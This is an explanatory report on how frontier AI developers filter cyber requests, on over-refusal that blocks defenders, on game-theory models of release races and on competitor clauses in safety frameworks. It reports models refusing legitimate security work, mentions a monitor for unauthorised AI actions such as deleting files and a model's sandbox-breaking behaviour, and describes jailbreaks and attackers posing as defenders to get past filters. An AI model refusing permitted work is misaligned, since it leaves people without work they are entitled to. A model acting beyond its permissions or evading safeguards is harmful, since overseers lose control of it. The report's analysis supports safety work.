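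OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3 with several layers of protection, including training the model itself to refuse more requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI designed its fixed jailbreak tests around attacks that worked on earlier models.

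A fast classifier outside the model picks out conversations about cybersecurity and sends them to a slower system trained to reason about safety. The slower system classifies the threat the response poses, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. For some uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer when it appears to be turning harmful. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse most dual-use work for an account it considers higher risk, and can suspend the account in more serious cases.

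The four private companies that tested Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

These layers also block a lot of defensive work. OpenAI gave Astra a set of requests to prove that a flaw was exploitable, which defenders do to decide what to fix first. The model completed 2.4% of them with ordinary safeguards and 92% with the looser settings intended for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for verified defenders. On requests to attack a system with permission, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber access to a small group of testers first and to Blue members later.

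Before the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that, without adequate safeguards, the abilities that help with this work could also make attackers more effective.

Some false alarms occur on tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks for unauthorised behaviour by Astra itself, such as deleting files the user never mentioned, and it can interrupt a long task on any subject. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. When a company's own software calls the model, the task stops.

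### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter will block mostly legitimate requests if attackers are rare among the people it screens. The figures in this example are an illustration and don't come from any developer. Imagine that customers send 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

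- It flags 990 of the 1,000 malicious requests and misses 10.
- It flags 49,950 of the 999,000 legitimate requests.
- It flags 50,940 requests altogether, and 990 of those, or about 2%, are malicious.

A reviewer would have to read about 51 flagged requests to find one attacker. Catching more attackers would barely change this, since the filter already catches nearly all of them. Halving the false alarm rate would help more, but the filter would still block about 25,000 legitimate requests, and only 4% of flagged requests would be malicious.

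Verification changes this calculation because the developer learns who sent a request, which the request itself doesn't show. Suppose verified users send 900,000 of the legitimate requests, plus 10 of the malicious ones from people who stole an account or lied about their plans. The developer stops filtering verified users and keeps the same filter for everyone else. About 1% of the requests that are still filtered are malicious, ten times the original share.

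The table compares this with the original filter and with a wider safety margin, which here catches 99.9% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 10% of legitimate ones.

| | Original filter | Wider safety margin | Verified users exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,950 | 99,900 | 4,950 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | 999 | About 980 |
| Malicious requests let through | 10 | 1 | About 20 |
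| Malicious share of blocked requests | 2% | 1% | 17% |

The wider margin stops nine more malicious requests and blocks almost 50,000 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have shut down a hospital. Exempting verified users removes 90% of the false alarms but doubles the number of malicious requests that get through. Developers reduce that risk by still monitoring verified accounts and blocking some requests even from verified users.

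Real attackers, unlike the ones in the example, can also reword a blocked request and try again, which makes a 99% filter weaker than it sounds. But an attack usually takes many steps, and each new attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

### Complaints from people whose work was blocked

Security professionals began complaining when they tried Fable 5 in June. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the security training organisation SANS Institute, told the news site CSO that his routine incident response and forensic work went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July list classes incident response as benign, so the classifiers were stopping work that Anthropic says they should allow. A French news report, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, describes similar frustration over simple tasks such as analysing code.

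Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, doubts that a filter can cleanly separate attack from defence. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), he explains that asking a model to exploit a bug can be essential to confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, found the models inconsistent, with limits that seemed to change from day to day, even inside the programmes for verified users. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards open-weight models such as the Chinese GLM, which they can run on their own machines without anyone's approval.

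Some people use local models to keep their work confidential, not just to avoid filters. Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of CrowdFense, called the verification programmes infantilising, but his team also keeps its work on finding and exploiting flaws off the cloud because it fears that details of a sensitive flaw could leak or end up in a future model's training data. It would probably keep that work local even if Anthropic and OpenAI removed every restriction.

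Hugging Face gave the most prominent example of a switch in July. Leading American models refused to analyse data from the attack on its systems, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Soni and Singh reported for Reuters. Its co-founder Clément Delangue then argued that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones", according to the news site teiss. Delangue has a commercial interest in that conclusion because Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, but the refusals did hinder a real investigation.

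Refusals are especially harmful during an attack, when a delay of hours can let the intruder reach more machines. Bianco (2026) calls this harm *The safety penalty* in an article of that name, which urges security teams to depend less on models that someone else can restrict. He wrote it for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, a Glasswing launch partner. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) warns that defenders will turn to Chinese models if American ones are "artificially hobbled".

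The developers have reason to be cautious. In several recent intrusions, attackers passed off their work to a model as legitimate defense, teiss reported. A model that helped every user who claimed to be responding to an incident would also help those attackers. The complaints show that blocked work is a problem for some experienced people, but not how many researchers have switched models or how much the filters hinder attackers.

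### How Anthropic narrowed its filters

Anthropic had said from the start that it would initially block too much. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune that Anthropic wanted to release the model to everyone as soon as it safely could and would improve the safeguards afterwards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Anthropic first relaxed its safeguards in biology, where Fable had been passing most requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that an update had cut these switches by about 85% in testing. Anthropic then relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Kelly quotes the company telling users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect an average of about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.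 Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described this as a response to a major criticism from developers.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in November Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before. Both could be true. In the example above, 98% of the blocked requests were legitimate, so a better classifier could block 55% fewer requests without letting through any more malicious ones. But a classifier that was only more lenient could produce the same reduction, so the figure needs to be read alongside tests of how much misuse still gets through.

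Complaints continued after these changes. On November 19, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how Claude Code had found a security flaw in a product that the writer, a senior engineer, was working on. The flaw needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption from the safeguards, the engineer would have had to show ID, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several days, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer pointed out that criminals can use open-weight models modified to remove refusals. Anthropic's July list for Fable 5 counts fixing an already identified flaw as benign, so the block was a false alarm if the same rules applied here.

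## What game theory predicts when rivals choose how openly to release

An engineer can try another company's model if Claude blocks their work, so a developer deciding how much to restrict has to consider what its rivals will allow. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions like this, where each party's result depends partly on what the others choose. A very simple game can show why competition could make access rules either looser or stricter.

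### A game with two developers

In a hypothetical example, two developers have equally capable models. Each either restricts its model to chosen users or releases it broadly. The numbers here don't describe any real company.

- If both restrict, each scores 0.
- If only one releases broadly, it gains *g* from new customers and pays *c*, its own cost from the harm people do with the model. Its rival loses *l* in custom.
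- If both release, neither takes customers from the other, and each pays (1 − *m*)*c*. Here *m* is how far the rival's model already serves attackers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (just as well).

The cost *c* includes only the developer's own losses, such as those from lawsuits, a damaged reputation or new regulation. The public's losses could be many times larger.

If the rival restricts, a developer scores *g* − *c* by releasing and 0 by restricting, so releasing is better when *c* is less than *g*. If the rival releases, the developer scores −(1 − *m*)*c* by releasing and −*l* by restricting, so releasing is better when *c* is less than *l*/(1 − *m*). With *g* = *l* = 4 and *m* = 0.5, releasing is better when *c* is below 4 in the first case and below 8 in the second.

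| Cost of harm (*c*) | Both restrict | Lone releaser | Its restricted rival | Both release | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 each | +1 | −4 | −1.5 each | Both release |
| 6 | 0 each | −2 | −4 | −3 each | Both restrict, or both release |
| 10 | 0 each | −6 | −4 | −5 each | Both restrict |

An outcome is stable if neither developer could do better by changing only its own choice. When the cost is 3, each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. The stable outcome is therefore that both release and score −1.5 each, although each would score 0 if both restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer gains by restricting alone, because it would then score −4.

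When the cost is 6, each developer does best by matching its rival. Releasing is 2 points worse than restricting if the rival restricts, and 1 point better if the rival releases, so a developer should release only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to release. A believable promise to restrict could keep both developers restricting, and a rumour of an imminent launch could lead both to release.

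When the cost is 10, a developer restricts even after its rival has released, since losing 4 in custom is better than paying 5.

The gap between the two limits comes from *m*. If *m* were 0, both limits would be 4, and the rival's choice would make no difference. The upper limit rises to 16 when *m* is 0.75 and to 40 when *m* is 0.9. The more useful the rival's model already is to attackers, the less extra harm a second release does. Some competitor clauses are based on the same reasoning.

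The two developers may make different choices. Suppose the cost is 3 but a developer that restricts access loses only 1, perhaps because few of its customers do security work. Then one developer releases and the other is content to hold back.

### What an open-weight model changes

Up to this point in the analysis, a developer that released alone bore the full loss, because attackers had no comparable model elsewhere. That changes if a third developer publishes its model's weights. *m* is then above 0 before either of the other two acts, and nobody can bring it back down by recalling the model.

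Suppose the open model already gives attackers half of what they would get from either closed model. A closed developer that releases alone now bears only half of *c*. If both closed developers release, each bears a quarter, assuming the rival's model covers half of what the open one leaves out. The limits on *c* double to 8 and 16. When *c* is 6, both developers now release, whereas mutual restraint used to be stable. When *c* is 10, mutual release becomes possible alongside mutual restraint. If the open model gives attackers 70% instead of half, both developers release even when *c* is 10.

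The third developer may publish for ordinary commercial reasons, without intending to weaken anyone else's safeguards. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that opening a model can help a developer cut costs or enter markets where buyers care about price.

A test score can't stand in directly for *m*, because *m* also depends on who can use the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that by April 30, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had found that a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. A model that strong adds little to *m* while its developer keeps attackers out, but a great deal once they can use it freely. In July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes as ahead of the best earlier open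 model's 24% but well behind the closed frontier. If an attack depends on a skill that the weaker model lacks entirely, a score of 32% overstates the model's usefulness for that attack.

### Theories of a race to the bottom

The outcome at a cost of 3 is a simple version of the hypothesized race to the bottom, in which competitors reduce their safeguards to keep up with one another until all of them are less safe than they would like.

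Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

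Suppose skill varies between 0 and 1, enmity is full and no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in either case. But a team in a field of five is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

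The race becomes even more dangerous when teams know how skilled they are. If each of the two teams learns its own skill, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. In this example, the probability is the same if everyone's skill is public. The leader then cuts safety if it sees a close rival. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win in a large field.

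Developers of cyber-capable models publish test scores and can use one another's products, so they know roughly how close the race is. That makes the result about information worrying. But the game-theory model assumes a single race with one winner, while AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies don't cut safety to reach the market first. They answer that regulation, liability and buyers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge a system's safety and the harm often falls on other people. For instance, a hospital hit by ransomware may not be a customer of the company whose model helped write the malware.

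They list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to something in the two-developer game.

| Condition | What it means in the release game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer thinks the other will probably restrict |
| Shared upside | Both do well when both restrict |
| Low exposure | A developer that restricts alone loses little (*l* is small) |
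| Low advantage | A developer that releases alone gains little (*g* − *c* is small or negative) |
| Shared downside | Both do badly when both release ((1 − *m*)*c* is large) |

An open-weight model works against the last two conditions. It makes releasing alone more attractive, and it makes mutual release less painful.

Newer models of development speed give similar results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster when their AI gets too far ahead of safety work. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable. In between, either racing or a safe pace can be stable, much as either outcome can at a cost of 6. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slowed down briefly while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5% less than if it had raced too, so racing was the better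 reply, even though both firms would have preferred to slow down together.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because the company's rivals only partly slow down. In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures are based on assumed inputs, so they are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

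Gan also finds that labs would slow down if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In the release game, openness by a third developer has nearly the opposite effect, leading the others to relax their access rules. Both effects could occur together, giving a company less reason to hurry its research and less reason to restrict access to the result.

### Mistaken releases without greed

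Developers can release too much even without commercial pressure. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who care only about the common good. Any one of them can take an action that affects everybody. Each honestly estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the person who overestimates it the most decides for the whole group.

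Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five.

The argument applies most clearly to open weights, because one developer can make them available to everyone by publishing them, and nobody can undo it. It can also work against release. If a shared defence project needs every developer to take part, the one that most overestimates the danger can stop the project by refusing.

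Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote or demand stronger evidence as the group gets larger. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

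Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection, that many advances came from people who ignored the majority. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this point. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. A developer that wrongly withholds open weights can at least publish them next month, though the delay does harm if defenders needed the model sooner.

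### How rivalry could tighten access

The opposite hypothesis, a race to the top, is that competition makes developers more careful. In the two-developer game, this happens if caution attracts customers or carelessness becomes more expensive. At a cost of 3, both developers release when *g* and *l* are 4. If cautious buyers reduce both values to 2, mutual restraint becomes stable, though mutual release remains stable too. If they reduce both to 1, each developer restricts access regardless of what its rival does.

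Reputation and liability work by raising *c*. They should deter a developer most when it releases alone, because it can't share the blame. But Askell and colleagues point out that because a company can't pay more than it owns, it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

Corporate buyers could reduce the reward for a reckless release by refusing to deal with the company responsible, but their caution could make AI safer for them without protecting anyone else. A bank, for example, will want a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files. It may not object to a model that writes exploits, and its security team may specifically want one.

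*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that demand from buyers or fear of costly regulation could make safety profitable, but warns that fierce competition may distort these incentives. Fear of regulation is weakened because one developer's accident can bring new rules for the whole industry. Each developer therefore wants its rivals to be careful but bears only part of the consequences of its own mistakes.

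Industries sometimes deal with this by policing themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. They report that people generally consider the inspection body more successful, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose real penalties.

A leader's safeguards can also spread by imitation. When the cost is 6 and one developer visibly restricts first, restricting becomes its rival's best reply. Copying safeguards also takes less work than inventing them. Once one company has published its identity checks or its categories of blocked requests, others can adapt them, and customers and officials can ask why they haven't. Askell and colleagues expect trust to build similarly, with one company's visible cooperation encouraging others to cooperate, and warn that distrust can spread the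 same way.

### Objections to race models

Real developers face each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single game. Suppose the cost is 3 and both developers restrict until one releases, after which both release every time. The developer that releases first gains 1 point immediately, then loses 1.5 points in every later round. Continuing to restrict is worthwhile if each developer values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. That condition isn't demanding if a round is one generation of models, lasting a few months.

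Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of a future race can hold firms to a safe pace. The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rivals notice. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increased the danger, since a company that sees a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. But their teams raced only once, so they couldn't retaliate later against a team that cheated. When companies compete over access rules, retaliating could mean releasing a dangerous model, which also harms everyone whose software attackers can then break into. If a company releases the model's weights openly, it can't restrict them again even if its rival agrees to return to stricter rules.

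The frontier also has only a few developers, so they can watch one another closely. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, the probability of a mistaken release is 29% with two developers and 50% with four. But having a small group helps only until someone outside it publishes a comparable model.

Askell and colleagues also caution that moving first may be worth less than race models assume. A later entrant can learn from the leader's mistakes and benefit from its research. If customers come back as soon as a cautious developer releases its model, *l* is small and the developer loses little by holding back.

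A game with only two choices, restricting or releasing, is also too simple, because developers can release a model with filters. Suppose the full cost of harm is 6, and filters reduce a developer's cost to 1 while letting it keep 3 of the 4 points it would gain from new customers. If its rival restricts, a filtered release scores 2, compared with 0 for restricting and −2 for releasing without filters. Developers would then compete over how strict their filters are, and in a race to the bottom they would loosen them in small steps.

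The most basic objection is that restraint may be the wrong goal. A price war hurts companies but helps their customers, and a release race could be similar if broad access helps defenders more than attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of one developer, a defender and an attacker. The defender is not finished until people have installed a patch, while the attacker needs only a working exploit.

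In Landolt and colleagues' game-theoretic model, when attackers and defenders moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders ended up only slightly better off. Defenders did better when they got the new model first. The best head start in the Mythos case was about 168 days, longer than the two months between Anthropic's partner-only release and its filtered one. That number is a weak guide to real schedules, because AI personas estimated the AI models' skills and the researchers had to choose how heavily to penalize delay. They also left competition between developers for future work. Their model assumes attackers stay one generation behind throughout the head start, but a rival's broad release could close that gap immediately.

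*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) accounts for such substitutes. Restriction delays only people who can't get a comparable model some other way, such as by stealing one or using a competitor's. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After a year of restriction, about 61% of those attackers would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders, so restriction would still be holding back a larger share of the defenders.

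But it has also held back nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who wouldn't have looked for a substitute. In Commey's model, the best policy ranges from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, depending on how much harm these attackers do. Competition that pushes developers towards broad release therefore doesn't always make the outcome worse.

### Predictions that events can test

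These theories differ in what they predict a rival will do in the weeks after a competitor moves. Observing the rival's response tests them only if the rival already has a comparable model, since a company with nothing similar to release may look restrained when it is merely behind.

| What drives the industry | Rival's response to a restriction | Rival's response to a broad release |
|---|---|---|
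| Low cost of harm (*c* = 3) | Releases broadly and takes the excluded customers | Releases broadly or loosens its filters |
| Middling cost (*c* = 6) | Restricts too | Releases broadly or loosens its filters |
| High cost (*c* = 10) | Restricts | Keeps its restrictions |
| Race to the top | Restricts, copies the leader's safeguards and advertises them | Keeps or tightens its restrictions and uses them to attract buyers |

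If a company restricts its model after a competitor does, that fits three of the four rows, so it would be weak evidence for any of them. A broad release soon after a competitor's restriction would be much more informative, because only the low-cost case predicts it. Seeing how the same company responds to both restrictions and broad releases would also help. If it follows its competitor each time, the middling case fits best.

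Release dates alone can mislead about whether a company changed its plans because of a rival. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models firms that take turns releasing products. Each firm follows its rival after one to two months when a release is cheap, and after five to six months when it is expensive. A launch six weeks after a competitor's could therefore be part of the normal cycle. A change to the access rules of a model already on sale is better evidence of a response to a rival, especially if the company had planned something different. Even then, the company may have loosened its filters because it built a more accurate classifier.

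Which restrictions a developer relaxes, and when, can help show why it relaxed them. If the reason is that attackers already have the ability elsewhere, we would expect the developer to unblock only the tasks that the other model can do. We would also expect it to respond to an open-weight model that takes none of its customers. If the developer is worried about sales, we would expect it to unblock the blocked tasks that customers complain about most, even those that no other available model can do.

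A company that is behind should be quicker to relax its access rules than the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar two-company game, in which an unsafe round moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but can eventually make it lose everything it has earned. A real company can't catch up technically by loosening its access rules, but it may win back customers.

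## Clauses that let a developer loosen its rules after a rival's release

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down what a competitor's behaviour would allow them to do. OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and made some of its strongest promises depend on how careful other developers are. Rivals can read both documents, so the clauses may affect what they do before either company invokes them.

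### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI may adjust its requirements "if another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed and assess that the adjustment doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The announcement doesn't specify more protective than what, but OpenAI presumably means the rival's safeguards.

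If a rival put a model as skilled as GPT-6 Astra on general sale without classifiers, OpenAI would first check whether the release let attackers do more than before. Its leadership would then decide whether to loosen its rules, with the usual internal advice and board oversight. OpenAI might let ordinary customers use Astra to prove that a flaw is exploitable, which its safeguards now mostly block. It would have to tell the public about the change and still block more than the rival did.

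Almost every step depends on OpenAI's own judgement. The announcement doesn't define "high-risk" or "comparable", and no outsider has to agree that the risks have changed. It also doesn't provide for restoring the old requirements if the rival adds safeguards or withdraws its model. But losing customers isn't a listed reason for an adjustment, so OpenAI couldn't openly use the clause just to win them back. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI announced it.

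Safeguards can use enough computing power to tempt a developer to adjust its requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a model needs. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for some of the training of its most capable models. A rival that skips it can use that computing power to improve its models or serve more customers. The clause refers to requirements in general, so OpenAI could cite it to justify lighter monitoring as well as looser access.

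The clause still appears to be in force. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. A rewrite has been under way since August, but OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it rated Astra as Critical on September 1, and it was using the same thresholds in November.

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to comply with the law. It sorts models into tiers by capability and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. This test makes no allowance for what rivals have released, so an adjustment that met the conditions of the competitor clause could still violate this framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating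 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### What Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This applied whether or not other developers made the same commitment.

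Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the two side by side for each dangerous ability. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. One such ability is helping someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against this at least as strong as they are now, whatever other developers do.

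Anthropic promises less about an AI that could automate the work of top research teams. It recommends that anyone developing such an AI make a strong argument that even a powerful state couldn't use the system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, records of all its critical AI development work and outside review of its risk reports. The company expects to lead the industry in these practices but says it can't guarantee how safe such an advanced AI would be.

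Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which no single company can produce the result everyone wants. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

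People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A personal post by someone at the company, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Even with that notice, the change matters because Anthropic can now follow a set procedure to release a model that failed the company's own test, whereas before it would have had to rewrite its policy in public first.

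### How Anthropic can go ahead despite high risk

The procedure applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry and justifies continuing partly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other available tools.

Anthropic must then explain its decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic may redact parts of the published version.

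Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve these reports. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's clause, because people outside management can refuse approval. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't promise to stay more protective than the least careful rival, but it plans to keep a fixed set of protections whatever others do.

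An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour would make Anthropic stricter. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
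| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk | Yes, until it can match them |
| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are both about to finish highly capable models. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it has no lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. This is true even if every other company is cautious. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic is unsure, because they require clear or strong evidence. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information about its rivals.

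These promises may soon matter in practice. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a November 10 securities filing that it had met the threshold for automating AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold.

On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April, Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it. The pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic gave up on acting alone when it rewrote the policy. However, Anthropic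 can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas its old commitment required it to meet a stated condition first.

### Whether anyone has used these clauses for hacking

No developer is known to have invoked a competitor clause for a cyber-capable model. If OpenAI invoked its clause, it would have to say so publicly. Its announcements about Astra instead describe delayed development and added safeguards.

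Anthropic's procedure doesn't directly cover such a release, because none of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 is for hacking. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one is for automated research. The policy therefore leaves access to Mythos and Fable largely to Anthropic's judgement at each launch.

Anthropic has nevertheless built a marginal-risk rule into its cyber filters, through the July categories that depend on what other widely available models can do. Those categories can change after a rival's release without a Risk Report, a board vote or a public announcement. This informal rule may affect more customers than either company's formal clause.

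Other developers also measure their models' risk relative to competitors'. Stelling and colleagues found this in several of the twelve company frameworks they assessed, and warn that it could lead the companies to weaken their standards together. They scored each framework against 65 criteria taken from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a company could be more or less careful than its score suggests. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

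### The marginal-risk argument and its weakness

If attackers can already get the same skill from another model, refusing to release a second model may prevent little harm and deprive defenders of a useful tool. This reasoning is especially attractive in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced skills are unlikely to stay with a few leading American companies for long.

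But two companies can each use the argument to justify their own release by pointing to the other's. If two equally capable models would each cause 100 units of harm when released alone, releasing both would also cause 100, because attackers need only one. Each company can then correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would eliminate the harm.

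A second model can add some risk even if it is identical to the first. An attacker banned by one developer can switch to the other's model. An attacker can also split an operation between the two services, so that each company has only some of the records it would need to recognise the operation.

The argument becomes more dangerous when companies use it repeatedly. Suppose the riskiest model on the market scores 100 on some measure of risk, and a rule allows each new release to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already out. The next model may score up to 110, and the one after that up to 121, because the 10% is now added to 110. The table compares the scores when every release uses the full allowance with those under a rule that always measures from the original 100.

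| Number of releases | Limit when measured from the riskiest model so far | Limit when measured from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 110 |
| 7 | 195 | 110 |
| 14 | 380 | 110 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 110 |

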